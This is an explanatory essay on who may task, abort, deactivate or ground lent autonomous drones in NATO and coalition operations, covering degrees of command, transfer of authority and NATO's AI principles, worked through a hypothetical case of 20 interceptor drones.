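# Authority to task and deactivate autonomous systems in NATO and coalition operations

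## How NATO commands forces it does not own

The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) is a military alliance of North American and European states. It has standing headquarters, commanders with staffs and written doctrine, but very few weapons. When it runs an operation, member states lend it ships, aircraft, missile batteries and drones, and each state keeps the final say over what it lends. Allies have had decades to work out who gives orders to the pilot of a crewed fighter jet. The question is harder for a drone that picks some of its own actions after launch, because more people can affect what it does: the state that owns it, the allied commander who directs it, the state whose airfield it uses and the engineers who maintain its software. Authority to task and deactivate such a system is the right to give it work and the right to stop it. Allies have to agree who holds each right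 before the system flies.

### Borrowed forces

The NATO Command Structure consists of permanent headquarters. The NATO Force Structure consists of the national and multinational forces that countries place at the Alliance's disposal, permanently or temporarily. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief by Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli published by the Estonian defence institute ICDS, explains that most forces stay under national command until governments transfer them.

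Under NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine* (2022), from which all other NATO doctrine derives, full command (the complete authority a nation holds over its own forces) exists only within national services, so no NATO or coalition commander holds it. Governments give these commanders a lesser degree of authority through a formal act called transfer of authority.

NATO does operate a few forces itself, including 14 AWACS radar aircraft from Geilenkirchen in Germany and five Phoenix surveillance drones from Sigonella in Italy, according to NATO's *Allied Command Operations (ACO)*. Both fleets are based on memoranda that the contributing countries signed. Unlike nearly everything else NATO commands, a Phoenix is not on loan from a single country.

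### From the Council to the unit

Authority starts with the North Atlantic Council, NATO's highest political body, which decides by consensus. The Military Committee, NATO's senior military authority, advises the Council and sits between it and the commanders. Below the Committee, the Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR) runs all NATO operations from a headquarters known as SHAPE. SACEUR also works out the command arrangements and designates the officers who will exercise authority at lower levels. The Military Committee endorses those arrangements and the Council approves them, so every member government can object to the chain of command before anyone uses it.

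Three joint force commands sit under SACEUR, at Brunssum in the Netherlands, Naples in Italy and Norfolk in the United States. Each plans and runs operations that combine land, sea and air forces. The component commands come next, and each handles one kind of force: Allied Air Command at Ramstein in Germany, Allied Maritime Command at Northwood in Britain and Allied Land Command at Izmir in Türkiye. For air forces, the chain of command continues through operations centres in Spain, Germany and Norway, then control centres, and ends at the squadron or battery.

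The component commands report directly to SHAPE but also support the joint force commands, so an air commander can have two superiors with a claim on the same aircraft. SACEUR deals with this by stating which commander is "supported" for a given mission and which is "supporting". NATO places the component commands at the operational level in its joint doctrine, alongside the joint force commands, but calls them tactical on its public page about the command structure. Anyone drafting an arrangement for a shared system would therefore do better to name the headquarters than the level.

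NATO has a special arrangement for air forces. Under its *Allied Joint Doctrine for Air and Space Operations* (2026), a single air commander, normally the head of Allied Air Command, directs them. This officer holds operational control, a delegated authority to direct assigned forces in specific missions. The reasoning is that aircraft are scarce and in high demand, so without a single commander they would be split into small groups doing whatever the nearest headquarters asked.

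NATO pairs this central control with what it calls decentralised execution, in which people closer to the action make the immediate decisions. The air commander may appoint a deputy for one area of operations and give that deputy some, all or none of the authority. Mission commanders on the ground, at sea or in the air may also receive the power to redirect flights to more urgent targets, provided they tell the air headquarters. In practice, several people may therefore exercise the air commander's authority at the same time.

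### One officer, two chains

SACEUR is by tradition an American who also commands US European Command, the headquarters for American forces in the region. NATO's *Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR)* describes both posts, which General Alexus Grynkewich of the US Air Force now holds. The arrangement dates from 1952. U.S. European Command's *History of Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR)* traces it to a plan by General Dwight Eisenhower, under which a four-star deputy would run the new American command and consult him only on basic policy and critical problems. The Joint Staff approved the plan on 23 May. General Matthew Ridgway succeeded Eisenhower as SACEUR a week later and agreed to hold both posts.

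One officer holds both an allied command and a national one, directing forces that nations, including the United States, have transferred to NATO as SACEUR, and American forces that Washington has kept as head of US European Command. The officer can validly order a Dutch drone brought down only as SACEUR, and an American drone that never transferred only as the American commander. If a document names the officer but not the post, a drone operator would have to guess which authority applies.

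### The changes of 2026

On 6 February 2026 the allies redistributed NATO's senior posts. All three joint force commands will go to Europeans: Norfolk to the United Kingdom, Naples to Italy, and Brunssum to Germany and Poland in rotation. The United States will take over Allied Maritime Command and keep the land and air commands, and so will lead all three theatre component commands. It will also keep the post of SACEUR. NATO said the changes would take effect gradually over the coming years, as officers finish their scheduled tours.

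Joint Force Command Norfolk was the first to change hands. General Nick Perry took command on 24 September 2026, the first British officer to do so (NATO, 2026). His American predecessor, Vice Admiral Doug Perry, had also led the US 2nd Fleet. Seapower Magazine's *Vice Adm. Doug Perry Passes the Watch of U.S. 2nd Fleet* (2026) reports that an American rear admiral became the fleet's acting commander at the same ceremony. The NATO command and the US fleet now have separate commanders in the same stretch of ocean. This makes it clearer which post an order comes from, but the two commanders must now consult each other on matters that one admiral could once settle alone.

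Italy had not yet taken over command at Naples on 14 October 2026. Admiral George M. Wikoff was still the commander there when he presided over a handover in NATO's Kosovo force that day (NATO, 2026).

The agreement changes who fills the posts but not what the holder of a post may do with a borrowed force. For shared air systems, this means the joint commander whose plan the drones serve will be a European, while the air commander who directs them and SACEUR, who is above both, will be Americans. Gilli and Gilli, in the ICDS brief, ask whether European-led commands have the staff, authority and access to capabilities that their new responsibilities require. This question would matter in practice if a joint commander in Brunssum wanted interceptors over one city and the air commander wanted them over another.

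### How a coalition differs

NATO has a chain of command in place before a crisis begins. An ad hoc coalition, a group of states that join up for one operation, has to build one quickly, and two methods are common.

In the first, one state leads. It supplies the core of the headquarters, and other states add staff and place their forces under its commander to a stated degree. Under the British edition of the joint doctrine, for example, when the United Kingdom leads, its permanent headquarters at Northwood becomes the core of the multinational one. In the second, each state keeps its own parallel chain of command and the commanders coordinate. In NATO's terms, unity of command means that all forces operate under one commander, whereas unity of effort means only that they work toward the same goals through clear coordination.

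The doctrine also uses "coalition" more narrowly than the press does, to mean partners who hand a defined part of their authority to a single body. Partners who work together without giving up any authority are in "cooperation". Many groups that the press would call coalitions might only be cooperating in this sense, so it is worth checking which term applies before assuming that anyone is in charge.

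If a lent drone goes wrong, a commander under NATO or a lead nation can send an order down an existing chain of command, within the limits of the authority each state has given. Under parallel chains, the commander has no right to give orders to another state's drone and has to call a counterpart and ask. If the two disagree, officers in NATO can refer the dispute to the strategic level, while parallel chains meet only at the level of governments.

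National chains of command continue to operate within NATO operations, as they do in coalitions. Britain keeps staff contacts in NATO's joint headquarters to retain oversight of its forces, and nations that lend aircraft send a representative, the red card holder, who may veto a task under national caveats. NATO adds an allied chain alongside the national ones, with definitions that everyone accepted in advance. A coalition can use those definitions too, and NATO offers its air doctrine as a framework for coalitions.

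### Uncrewed, automated, autonomous

People often confuse the terms *uncrewed*, *automated* and *autonomous*. *Uncrewed* means only that no one is on board. People on the ground fly the uncrewed Phoenix drones at Sigonella, for example. An *automated* system follows fixed rules, so someone who knows the rules and the input can predict what it will do. A ship's gun that fires by itself at anything approaching fast enough is automated, even with a full crew present. An *autonomous* system, as the term is used here, chooses some of its own actions after activation, such as which of several incoming drones to chase and by what route.

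That last definition is a working one. In its air doctrine of February 2026, NATO noted that states had not agreed on the definitions or characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons, though government experts were discussing them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons. Two allies can therefore sign a document about "autonomous systems" and have different machines in mind. It would be safer for the document to list what the system does without a person, such as searching, choosing a target, manoeuvring or firing.

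A drone can also change category during a flight. A pilot may launch it by remote control, it may then follow a fixed route, and near the end it may select a target. This affects authority because a remotely piloted drone has a person at the controls who can receive and obey an order to stop. NATO's doctrine treats communications as more critical for uncrewed aircraft than for crewed ones because most uncrewed aircraft need a nearly continuous signal for flight and payload control. A drone that decides more for itself needs that signal less to keep going, so it is less certain that anyone can stop it.

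### Five acts that need an owner

"Control" of a drone covers at least five acts, and different people may hold the authority for each.

| Act | What a person decides | What happens to an interceptor drone |
|---|---|---|
| Task | To give it a job | It launches, or moves to a new patrol area |
| Engage | That it attacks a particular target | It fires or collides |
| Abort | To stop one action | It breaks off, stays in the air and can take another task |
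| Deactivate | To switch it off | It lands or comes down, and leaves a gap in the defence |
| Ground | To keep it from further use | It stays down until someone lifts the ban |

Tasking has the most developed paperwork. Air headquarters issue an air tasking order, a schedule that lists the missions for a set period, and staff can revise it while aircraft are flying. A drone may be on the list even if the air commander has no authority to task it, because NATO includes some national aircraft only to prevent accidents. NATO states that listing an uncrewed aircraft changes neither command relationships nor tasking authority. Drones under 150 kilograms usually do not need to be listed unless they fly at heights where they could get in the way of other aircraft.

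Tasking a system and engaging a target are separate decisions. A commander may send a drone on a six-hour patrol without deciding that it should attack anything. NATO's air doctrine also warns against confusing combat engagement with targeting, the process in which staffs select and prioritise targets.

The last three acts, aborting an attack, deactivating a drone and grounding it, are distinct, though people tend to lump them together as "the off switch". During a raid, a commander might want to abort one bad attack but keep the drone active, because otherwise the next incoming missile would get through. Deactivating a drone above a town is also dangerous. Grounding doesn't require a radio link. A state can ground a drone by refusing it permission to take off, and a mechanic can do so by declining to sign a form.

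NATO's joint doctrine defines delegated authority in terms of assigning missions, deploying units and directing movements. None of these definitions mentions switching equipment off. Crewed aircraft had little need for such a provision, because commanders could order the pilot to land. For an autonomous system, the drafters have to write that provision themselves.

### A case to work with

In a hypothetical case, State A owns 20 autonomous interceptor drones, built to find and destroy hostile drones. It has lent them to NATO, and a NATO air commander directs them. They fly from an airfield in State B, and State C's radar supplies the locations for them to search. A company in State D wrote their software and sends updates.

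Each of these parties has some influence over the drones. State A keeps full command, and the air commander has only the degree of authority that State A transferred. State B controls the runway, and its citizens live under the flight path. State C has no obvious right to give the drones orders, but its operators could cut the radar feed that cues them. The company has no military authority, but a faulty update could ground all 20 drones overnight without any officer deciding to ground them.

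Suppose one of the drones turns towards the wrong aircraft during a raid. The air commander's staff want to abort the attack and keep the drone flying. State B wants it switched off before it crosses a city. An official in State A wants all 20 on the ground until someone has found the fault, and the company's engineers say they can fix it remotely within the hour. Which of them may task the drones, approve an attack, abort it, deactivate the drone or ground the fleet? Whose order should the operator at the console follow if two orders arrive at once?

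## Testing a system against NATO's AI principles

Before allies settle who may direct a lent drone, they need some assurance that it is fit to lend. Their shared standard is NATO's six Principles of Responsible Use, which defence ministers endorsed in October 2021 as part of the Alliance's first AI strategy. NATO and the allies committed to following the principles throughout the life of the AI systems they develop or consider deploying. The commitment therefore covers State A's 20 interceptors, although NATO doesn't own them.

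### What the six principles require

The *lawfulness* principle requires developers and users to comply with national and international law, including the law of armed conflict and human rights law where they apply. A shared system can come under several national laws at once, because its owner, host and operator may belong to different states. Allies also have not all ratified the same treaties.

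The *responsibility and accountability* principle calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and for clear human responsibility. The person responsible for a purely national weapon is in a single chain of command, but a lent weapon involves more than one chain, so someone has to write down who in each chain is responsible for what.

*Explainability and traceability* means that people can understand the system to an appropriate degree and review how it works. NATO allows checks at NATO level, at national level or both. A country can therefore validate its own drone without sharing the results with the allies who fly beneath it.

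*Reliability* is probably the hardest principle for a borrowed system to meet. Each application needs explicit, well-defined use cases, and developers must test its safety, security and robustness within them for as long as it is in service. Lending a drone usually changes the use case. The drone flies in different airspace, with cues from a different radar and under a different headquarters, so the owner's earlier tests may no longer cover what it does.

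*Bias mitigation* requires steps to minimise unintended bias in development, use and data sets. Elsewhere in the strategy, NATO explains this in terms of traits such as gender and ethnicity, which are more relevant to software that classifies people than to an interceptor drone. For an interceptor, the nearest equivalent is training data with many examples of one ally's aircraft and very few of another's.

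The remaining principle, *governability*, bears most directly on who can stop a system.

### Reading the governability clause

NATO's governability principle requires developers and users to keep AI to its intended functions. It also requires appropriate human-machine interaction and a way to detect and prevent unintended consequences. People must have "the ability to take steps, such as disengagement or deactivation" if a system shows unintended behaviour.

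Disengagement seems to correspond to aborting an attack, and deactivation to switching the drone off. The phrase "such as disengagement or deactivation" gives both only as examples, so grounding a fleet would count as a step too. But because of the "or", a drone that its operators can switch off but cannot call away from a single target arguably complies, even though calling it away would be more useful in the middle of a raid.

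The trigger is unintended behaviour, and allies may disagree about whose intention counts. Suppose an interceptor drone chases the wrong aircraft because State C's radar sent it a bad track. The drone did what its programmers intended with the data it had. State B would still call this unintended behaviour, while the company in State D might call it a radar fault. The trigger also doesn't cover any case in which the drone works as intended but someone wants it stopped, for instance because a rescue helicopter has entered the area or State B has withdrawn permission to fly over a city.

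NATO did not specify who may act. The clause does not mention a nation, a commander, an operator or a company, or, strictly speaking, a human being. The Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory committee, was more explicit on the last point in its earlier *AI Principles* (2019), which recommended "human or automated disengagement or deactivation". Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense* took this to include systems that shut themselves off when they begin to go off course.

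The US Department of Defense adopted a shorter version in 2020 without the words "human or automated", and NATO's clause closely resembles it. The same NATO sentence also requires human-machine interaction, which supports the usual reading that people must hold the ability. Still, a manufacturer could argue that a drone that lands itself after detecting a fault satisfies the clause, even if no allied officer can bring it down.

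Not saying who should act does little harm in the American version, because one department owns the systems and commands the people who use them. The omission matters more in NATO's version, which applies very similar wording to weapons that an owner, a borrower, a host, a radar supplier and a software company can all affect.

The principles also leave existing national and international obligations unchanged. If State A's law allows only its own officers to deactivate its weapons, the governability principle does not override that law. If State B's aviation law lets its authorities order any aircraft to land, that law also remains in force, and both laws could apply to the same drone.

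### The Review Board and its missing standard

In October 2022 defence ministers endorsed an Autonomy Implementation Plan, in which NATO confirmed that the six principles apply to autonomous systems that use AI and described them as a "common baseline to assure trustworthiness and interoperability". An automated gun without AI may therefore fall outside them. For lethal autonomous weapons, NATO also undertook to follow the guiding principles that parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed in 2019, under which the law of armed conflict continues to apply in full.

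The ministers also set up the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to turn the principles into something people can use. Each ally nominates one member. The board's most important planned product was a certification standard for responsible AI.

NATO's (2022) founding summary shows that such a certificate could prove little about a lent drone. The Board planned a process standard, which covers how a team builds and checks a system more than how the finished drone behaves. Project leaders inside NATO assess their own adherence to the principles. NATO's own bodies must comply with the standard once it is published, but allies may use it or ignore it, so State A could lend its interceptors without consulting it. The Board must also avoid raising "unnecessary barriers" to the rapid adoption of AI.

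The Board began work on the standard at its meeting of 7 February 2023 and was to finish it by the end of that year. The standard was meant to translate the principles into "concrete checks and balances", notably on governability, traceability and reliability (NATO, 2023). The drafters of a sharing arrangement need something close to this.

There is no public sign that the Board has finished. *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, 2024), a set of slides by an adviser at NATO headquarters, still presented standards, assessments and toolkits as the Board's task and did not mention an issued certification standard. The timeline on NATO's *Innovation and technology* page, updated on 30 November 2026, records the start of the work but not its completion.

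NATO has an assessment tool. Matthew Johnson, then the Pentagon's director for responsible AI, told a conference in 2024 that his team had worked with NATO to develop a version of its Responsible AI Toolkit mapped to NATO's principles. The American original is an interactive checklist that anyone can consult online. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing ‘Responsible AI’ guides for defense, intelligence, interagency* (2024) reports that the NATO version is not public.

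Johnson hoped that allies with aligned processes could accept each other's certifications instead of repeating the tests. This would save State B a good deal of work, but only if State A had tested its drones for flights from State B's airfield using State C's radar. Sharing certifications would also not settle whose order to obey.

### What the 2024 revision added

Allied leaders endorsed a revised AI strategy at their Washington summit in July 2024. NATO kept the six principles and added new outcomes, including growing interoperability between all AI systems in the Alliance and an Alliance-wide landscape for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. It also promised more standards, assessment templates and review processes.

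Testing facilities must be able to determine whether an AI application is safe to use and consistent with the principles under varied technological, procedural and operational conditions. Procedural conditions matter for a shared drone because a stop command that works in a laboratory is useless in a raid if the person who wants to send it must first call officials in another capital.

The test centres belong to DIANA, NATO's accelerator for companies developing defence technology. DIANA's network had 182 centres in March 2024, and NATO (2026) reported 200 in February 2026. A separate NATO range for uncrewed systems, in Latvia, started its first test campaign in March 2026. State A therefore has many places to test its drones, but without an agreed standard, a test centre would have to ask State A what counts as a pass.

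Commercial pressure may soon make this more awkward. At the Ankara summit in July 2026, allies announced a programme to invest more than $40 billion in counter-drone capabilities over five years. It includes a marketplace for systems that NATO describes as "NATO-tested" and "NATO-compatible". Interceptors like State A's are obvious candidates. A buyer who sees these labels should find out whether the testers checked only hit rates and radio formats, or also whether an allied headquarters could call off the drone.

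The goal of interoperability makes the question of authority more urgent. At present, State B may be unable to stop State A's drone simply because State B's consoles don't work with it. Once they do, only an agreement would prevent State B's officers from switching the drone off. The public summary of the revised strategy mentions accountability in human-machine teaming as an issue that deserves attention, but it does not specify who may deactivate a system.

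### The short version in air doctrine

People who run air operations are more likely to consult their doctrine than an AI strategy. NATO's air doctrine, AJP-3.3 Edition C (February 2026), restates the principles in one short paragraph, 1.16. Under it, forces will operate weapons that use AI, including uncrewed aircraft, with appropriate levels of judgment and care and with clear human responsibility. Weapon systems may work in automatic modes, but "there is appropriate human-machine interaction".

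The passage on judgment and responsibility comes almost word for word from the 2021 strategy. NATO kept only the human-machine interaction from the governability principle, and left out the detection of unintended consequences and the ability to disengage or deactivate. An air commander who relied on paragraph 1.16 would know that somebody must be responsible for State A's drones, but would find no requirement there that anybody be able to stop them. The 2021 commitment still stands, since a paragraph of doctrine doesn't repeal it, but a drafter who wants an operational document to require the ability to deactivate should cite the strategy itself.

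Three nations had recorded specific reservations to the doctrine by the time NATO issued it. France's concerned the tasking of nuclear-capable aircraft, Croatia's concerned its own air structures, and Sweden's concerned the classification of aircraft by generation. None concerned paragraph 1.16, whose wording allies evidently find easy to accept, perhaps because it commits them to little.

### Newer texts

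NATO still presented its 2021 and 2024 AI strategies as current in November 2026, and no later AI strategy has replaced them. The Alliance Digital Strategy of January 2026 is the closest to a successor. It calls for faster and wider use of AI in NATO's digital services "with consideration for" the principles (NATO, 2026), which is weaker wording than the 2021 promise that applications would be "in accordance with" them.

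Unlike the AI strategies, the digital strategy becomes mandatory for nations when they join the shared networks that NATO sets up for its operations, though it is otherwise advisory. It would bind State A once its drones' control system joined such a network. However, the strategy's AI clause concerns NATO's digital services, so it is doubtful that the clause applies to the targeting software inside a national drone.

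Air power specialists still regarded the practical work on NATO's AI principles as unfinished in the summer of 2026. JAPCC's *Autonomous Collaborative Platforms* (2026), a white paper from an air power centre in Germany that does not represent NATO policy, recommends applying the principles consistently to autonomous aircraft that fly alongside crewed ones. It also recommends defining authority, responsibility and rules of engagement (the orders that set when and how forces may use force) for autonomous action where an enemy contests the area, which suggests that these had not yet been defined.

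### A baseline without a pass mark

The obvious criticism of the principles is that they don't set thresholds. Three of the six depend on the word "appropriate" or "appropriately", and none includes a number. State A could give the power to deactivate the drones to a single officer in its capital or to every console operator in the theatre, and an assessor would struggle to fail either arrangement on the text alone.

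NATO meant its AI principles as a common baseline on which allies would build more detailed practices. Stanley-Lockman (2021), in *Responsible and Ethical Military AI*, found that France had published developed views, that Britain and Canada were still forming theirs, and that Germany and the Netherlands had barely begun. She warned that such differences could lead allies to field systems under different legal authorisations and rules of engagement, and leave their forces unable to work together. She chose not to cover autonomous weapons, so her evidence is about military AI in general. CEPA's *NATO leadership on ethical AI is key to future interoperability* made a similar case for a NATO-led effort before NATO had adopted its principles.

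NATO also wrote the principles to cover every type of AI application. A requirement to stop within two seconds might make sense for an interceptor but would be meaningless for software that forecasts spare parts.

The reply explains why the 2021 text is so general. It is less useful to someone who must accept or refuse 20 drones now, because the standard that would have supplied the detail is, as far as the public record shows, almost three years overdue. *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence* (Burak Oktenli, Global Security Review, 2026) proposes published national authority profiles and a shared halt procedure, which would fill part of the gap if allies adopted them.

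Even so, the baseline has some practical value in a negotiation. State A has already promised governability, so State B can ask to see how governability works in practice without seeming to distrust an ally. The two states and NATO will have to set the thresholds for each system.

### Questions for an assessor

An assessor can turn each principle into a question that has a checkable answer. For the interceptors, the questions might look like this.

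| Principle | Question | What to check in the case |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Whose lawyers reviewed the system, and for use over which territory? | State A's review covers flights over State B |
| Responsibility and accountability | Which post answers for each of the five acts, from tasking to grounding? | The arrangement lists a post for each act, in a stated chain of command |
| Explainability and traceability | Who can reconstruct a decision, and from which records? | The logs link State C's radar tracks to the drone's choices and its software version |
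| Reliability | Do the tests match the planned use? | State A tested the drones with State C's radar, and repeats the tests after each company update |
| Governability | Who can notice a fault and stop the drone, how quickly, and what does it do next? | Staff have rehearsed an abort and a deactivation with all the parties |
| Bias mitigation | Which aircraft are rare or missing in the training data? | The data include State B's police and rescue drones |

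The governability row needs the most work. The parties should first replace "unintended behaviour" with events that an operator can see on a screen, such as a drone leaving its patrol area or pursuing a track that no one has approved. They should then add the cases that the 2021 wording misses, where the drone is working properly but still has to stop. Without these changes, the operator would have to diagnose a software fault before knowing whether they had the right to stop the drone.

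They then need a time limit, measured from the moment someone notices the problem. State C's radar operators may be the first to see an interceptor drone turn towards the wrong aircraft. If they have to tell State A's liaison officer, who tells the air commander's staff, who tell the console operator, the drone may reach the aircraft before the operator gets the order. Whether the signal then reaches the drone is an engineering matter, but a rehearsal can expose the delay among the people without special equipment.

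The assessor should also ask what the drone does after it receives the order. If deactivating it over State B's city might drop it on a street, the sensible instruction is to abort the mission first and deactivate the drone over open ground. State B's officials should see this sequence before they insist on a right to switch the drones off.

On the facts so far, State A may well have good test results for the drones themselves, but its file would lack a named post with the right to abort or deactivate. Nothing shows that anyone has tested the drones on State C's radar, either. An assessor could reasonably clear the drones for trials over empty ground at State B's airfield and withhold approval for flights over the city until the parties fill both gaps.

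## Transferring a national system to a NATO commander

If State A fills the gaps in its test file and still wants to lend NATO its 20 interceptors, it has to decide how much authority to transfer with them. Allies express this in five standard degrees of command, which they developed for forces with people in them. The degree State A chooses will settle most questions about who may task the drones, but far fewer about who may stop them.

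### The five degrees

All five definitions are in the joint doctrine that NATO issued in 2022. The three broadest appear again, with the same wording, in NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025). From widest to narrowest:

- Full command, which stays with the nation, covers every aspect of operations and administration. State A's defence chief could send the drones anywhere, or scrap them.
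- Operational command (OPCOM) lets a commander assign missions, deploy units, reassign forces and delegate lower degrees of authority. It leaves out responsibility for administration. Its holder could move the drones from guarding a city to guarding a port.
- Operational control (OPCON) lets a commander deploy forces and direct them in specific missions or tasks, usually within limits of function, time or location. The holder may assign tactical command or control to others, but may not employ parts of a unit separately and gains no administrative or logistic control. Its holder could send the drones on patrols that the agreed plan covers.
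- Tactical command lets a commander give forces tasks within a mission that a higher authority has set. Its holder could tell the drones to guard the power station tonight instead of the bridge.
- Tactical control is the detailed, usually local, direction of movements that a task requires. Its holder could tell a drone to turn east and climb.

Nations normally transfer either operational command or operational control. A commander with operational command, usually SACEUR, can use the forces throughout an assigned area of operations, while one with operational control can use them only within the strategic plan that the North Atlantic Council approved. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *Multi-Domain Command and Control* (2024) adds that only a commander with operational command may "task organize" a force, which means regrouping its units to suit a mission.

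NATO also distinguishes between transferring authority and delegating it. State A transfers authority when it moves the drones from its own chain of command to SACEUR's. SACEUR delegates authority when passing some of it down to the air commander. Commanders cannot delegate more authority than they received, so State A's terms limit the authority of everyone below SACEUR. SACEUR may also delegate less than he or she received, for example by keeping operational command and giving the air commander only operational control.

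### What each degree allows

In the table below, "stated" means the answer comes from NATO's definitions or its explanation of them. "Inferred" means the answer is an interpretation of those definitions for an autonomous system, and a lawyer could dispute it. "Withdraw" means to take the drones back from NATO.

| Act | Full command | Operational command | Operational control | Tactical command | Tactical control |
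|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assign a mission | Yes (stated) | Yes (stated) | Yes, within set limits (stated) | Tasks only (stated) | No (stated) |
| Change the mission | Yes (stated) | Yes (stated) | Only within the approved plan (stated) | Tasks only (inferred) | No (inferred) |
| Split the unit | Yes (stated) | Yes (stated) | No, unless agreed (stated) | No (inferred) | No (inferred) |
| Delegate further | Yes (stated) | Yes (stated) | Yes (stated) | Tactical control only (stated) | No (inferred) |
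| Abort an action | Yes (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | Can turn the drone away (inferred) |
| Deactivate | Yes (inferred) | Can land it; switching off is unclear (inferred) | Can land it; switching off is unclear (inferred) | Can land it at most (inferred) | Can land it at most (inferred) |
| Withdraw | Yes (inferred) | No (inferred) | No (inferred) | No (inferred) | No (inferred) |

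Every answer in the last three rows is inferred. The inference about aborting is fairly safe. A commander who may send a drone on a task can surely call it off, and even a commander with only tactical control can turn it away, since tactical control covers movement. The right to fire at a particular target is a separate authority, which none of the five degrees gives by itself.

Authority to deactivate a drone is harder to establish than authority to task it. A commander who directs a drone's movements can presumably order it to land. But cutting its power or revoking its encryption keys is closer to maintenance or administration, and operational control excludes administrative and logistic control.

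An air commander might reply that anyone responsible for a force may switch off a dangerous part of it, and that nothing in the definitions forbids this. Most officers would probably agree in an emergency. The argument is weaker for a precautionary shutdown, when a software update looks suspicious but no drone has misbehaved. State A and the air commander are most likely to disagree then, because State A is worried about its property and the commander is worried about a gap in the defence.

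### Can the commander split a swarm?

A commander with operational control may not assign separate tasks to parts of a unit. NATO's 2025 doctrine requires a force's structure to stay intact unless the parties agree otherwise, because its parts may share supplies and support, or a multinational contribution may work only as a whole. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2011), an edition since replaced, already contained the restriction, which was presumably written with battalions and squadrons in mind.

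Suppose State A transfers its 20 drones as a single unit. The air commander wants to keep 12 near the city and send 8 to a port 200 kilometres away, with their own launch crew and a different headquarters directing them. That looks like separate employment, and a commander with only operational control would need State A's consent.

However, the restriction probably does not prohibit sending eight drones to a different patrol area for an hour. Air commanders routinely send aircraft from one squadron on different flights, and this is not regarded as breaking up the squadron, because the aircraft return to the same base, mechanics and commander.

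A true swarm complicates this because its drones may depend on one another. If they pool their sensor data and divide targets among themselves, removing eight changes how the other 12 behave. State A may have tested groups of 20 but never a group of 12. NATO's reason for keeping a unit intact would then apply more strongly to the swarm than to a squadron of crewed jets, whose pilots can fly alone. By this reading, even the one-hour patrol would need State A's agreement.

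The software may also divide the swarm without an order, for example when two raids arrive from opposite directions. The restriction covers what a commander may assign, so the commander has arguably done nothing wrong. But a commander who sets a task knowing that the software will divide the swarm gets the same result as one who orders the split.

State A could avoid the argument by transferring operational command, but the commander who received it could then also use the drones anywhere in the area of operations. Transferring operational control and specifying what counts as a unit would be less drastic. If State A lends four units of five drones, each tested as a group of five, the air commander can send them to four places without dividing any of them. This works only if each group can operate without the other groups' sensors and has access to a control station.

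If SACEUR holds operational command and the air commander holds operational control, the air commander can ask SACEUR for permission to split the unit, and State A might learn of the split only afterwards. A state that wants to be asked first should make that a condition of the transfer.

### From request to handover

NATO planning addresses the degree of command before any nation has promised forces. In the process described in NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026), the Council approves SACEUR's strategic concept for the operation and releases a Force Activation Directive. Nations then receive an activation warning with a provisional list of the forces needed. For each force, they need to know the capability, the date, the destination, the order of arrival and the command authority they would transfer.

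State A therefore learns what NATO wants before making an offer. This is the best time to bargain, because planners can still change the list and nobody is relying on the drones yet. The critical items on the list do not include how much the drones may do on their own or whose software they run, so State A will have to raise both.

Governments then offer forces. The 2011 edition of NATO's operations doctrine describes this stage more fully. SACEUR collects informal offers, calls a force generation conference with all potential contributors, and then summarises the proposed force. Planners also set requirements for training and certifying the forces. For contributors outside NATO, the certifying body records the force's equipment and communications, any national limits on its use, and how well it works with other forces. An assessor could use the same headings for State A's drones and add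 one for software.

Once the Council has approved the operation plan, it releases an Execution Directive. Allied Command Operations, the organisation under SACEUR, then issues an Activation Order, which starts the release of national forces and the transfer of authority. If the Council has authorised some forces to deploy early, a separate message starts the process for them. After the transfer, an operations centre at SHAPE makes sure that the NATO commander receiving the force has the specified degree of authority over it.

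The 2025 doctrine is inconsistent about when the transfer takes place. In one passage, nations authorise it when their forces arrive in the joint operations area, the zone SACEUR defines for the operation. In another, they transfer their forces in an assembly area or at the point of embarkation, as early as is feasible. The 2011 edition generally used arrival, so the first passage may be left over from it. The difference is a few days of rail travel for an armoured brigade, but for State A it could determine who is in charge when the drones first fly from State B's airfield.

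Until the transfer, the nation controls its own force and is responsible for training it. In the 2011 edition, NATO stated more bluntly that its commanders had no authority before the transfer and could only plan. The drones still need trials with State C's radar, and if State A holds those trials before the transfer, they would take place under State A's command. A NATO officer who saw something alarming during the trials could ask for an abort but not order one. State A would also need State B's clearance to bring the drones into the country.

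### Taking the drones back

At the end of an operation, authority over the forces returns to the nations that contributed them. SACEUR keeps operational command until that transfer, unless a nation never granted it. The joint commander should keep operational control while the forces are deployed in the area. NATO regards bringing forces home as a separate operation, and planners should settle its command arrangements in advance.

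That suits an orderly departure, but State A may want its drones back sooner, perhaps because a fault has appeared or war threatens its own territory. NATO describes the original transfer as conditional, and State A never gave up full command, so its right to end the loan is strong in principle, but how quickly it can do so is less clear. Within NATO's chain of command, a commander who delegates authority can always change the conditions and can step in to take it back. This rule applies between commanders and their subordinates, however, and State A is neither superior nor subordinate to SACEUR.

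A notice period for withdrawal would remove most of the doubt. The parties could agree on 48 hours' notice for ordinary withdrawal and allow immediate withdrawal for a safety fault. They should also agree that authority transfers only when the drones are on the ground. Otherwise a drone could take off under one commander and another could take over mid-attack.

State A also keeps a slower form of control through rotation, because contributing nations have the final say, in coordination with the NATO commander, over when they replace their forces. Rotating a battalion brings in fresh soldiers, but State A might swap all 20 drones for a newer model that behaves differently. Replacements should therefore go through the same tests as the originals.

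### What the owner keeps

When a nation transfers personnel to NATO, they always remain under that nation's full command, including its regulations and discipline. NATO commanders may have only limited influence over maintenance, supply and movement. No NATO commander has administrative control, which covers matters such as personnel and supply. A nation may grant some logistics control in its transfer of authority letter, but under NATO joint doctrine this gives no authority over resources held by a national support unit, except as agreed. The red card holder may also refuse a particular task.

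When State A retains control of maintenance for a crewed jet, it decides when mechanics change the oil. For autonomous drones, if maintenance includes software, the same power lets State A change how they choose targets while a NATO commander is responsible for their missions. This would be like retraining all the pilots in a crewed squadron overnight, and State A might tell the commander only afterwards or not at all.

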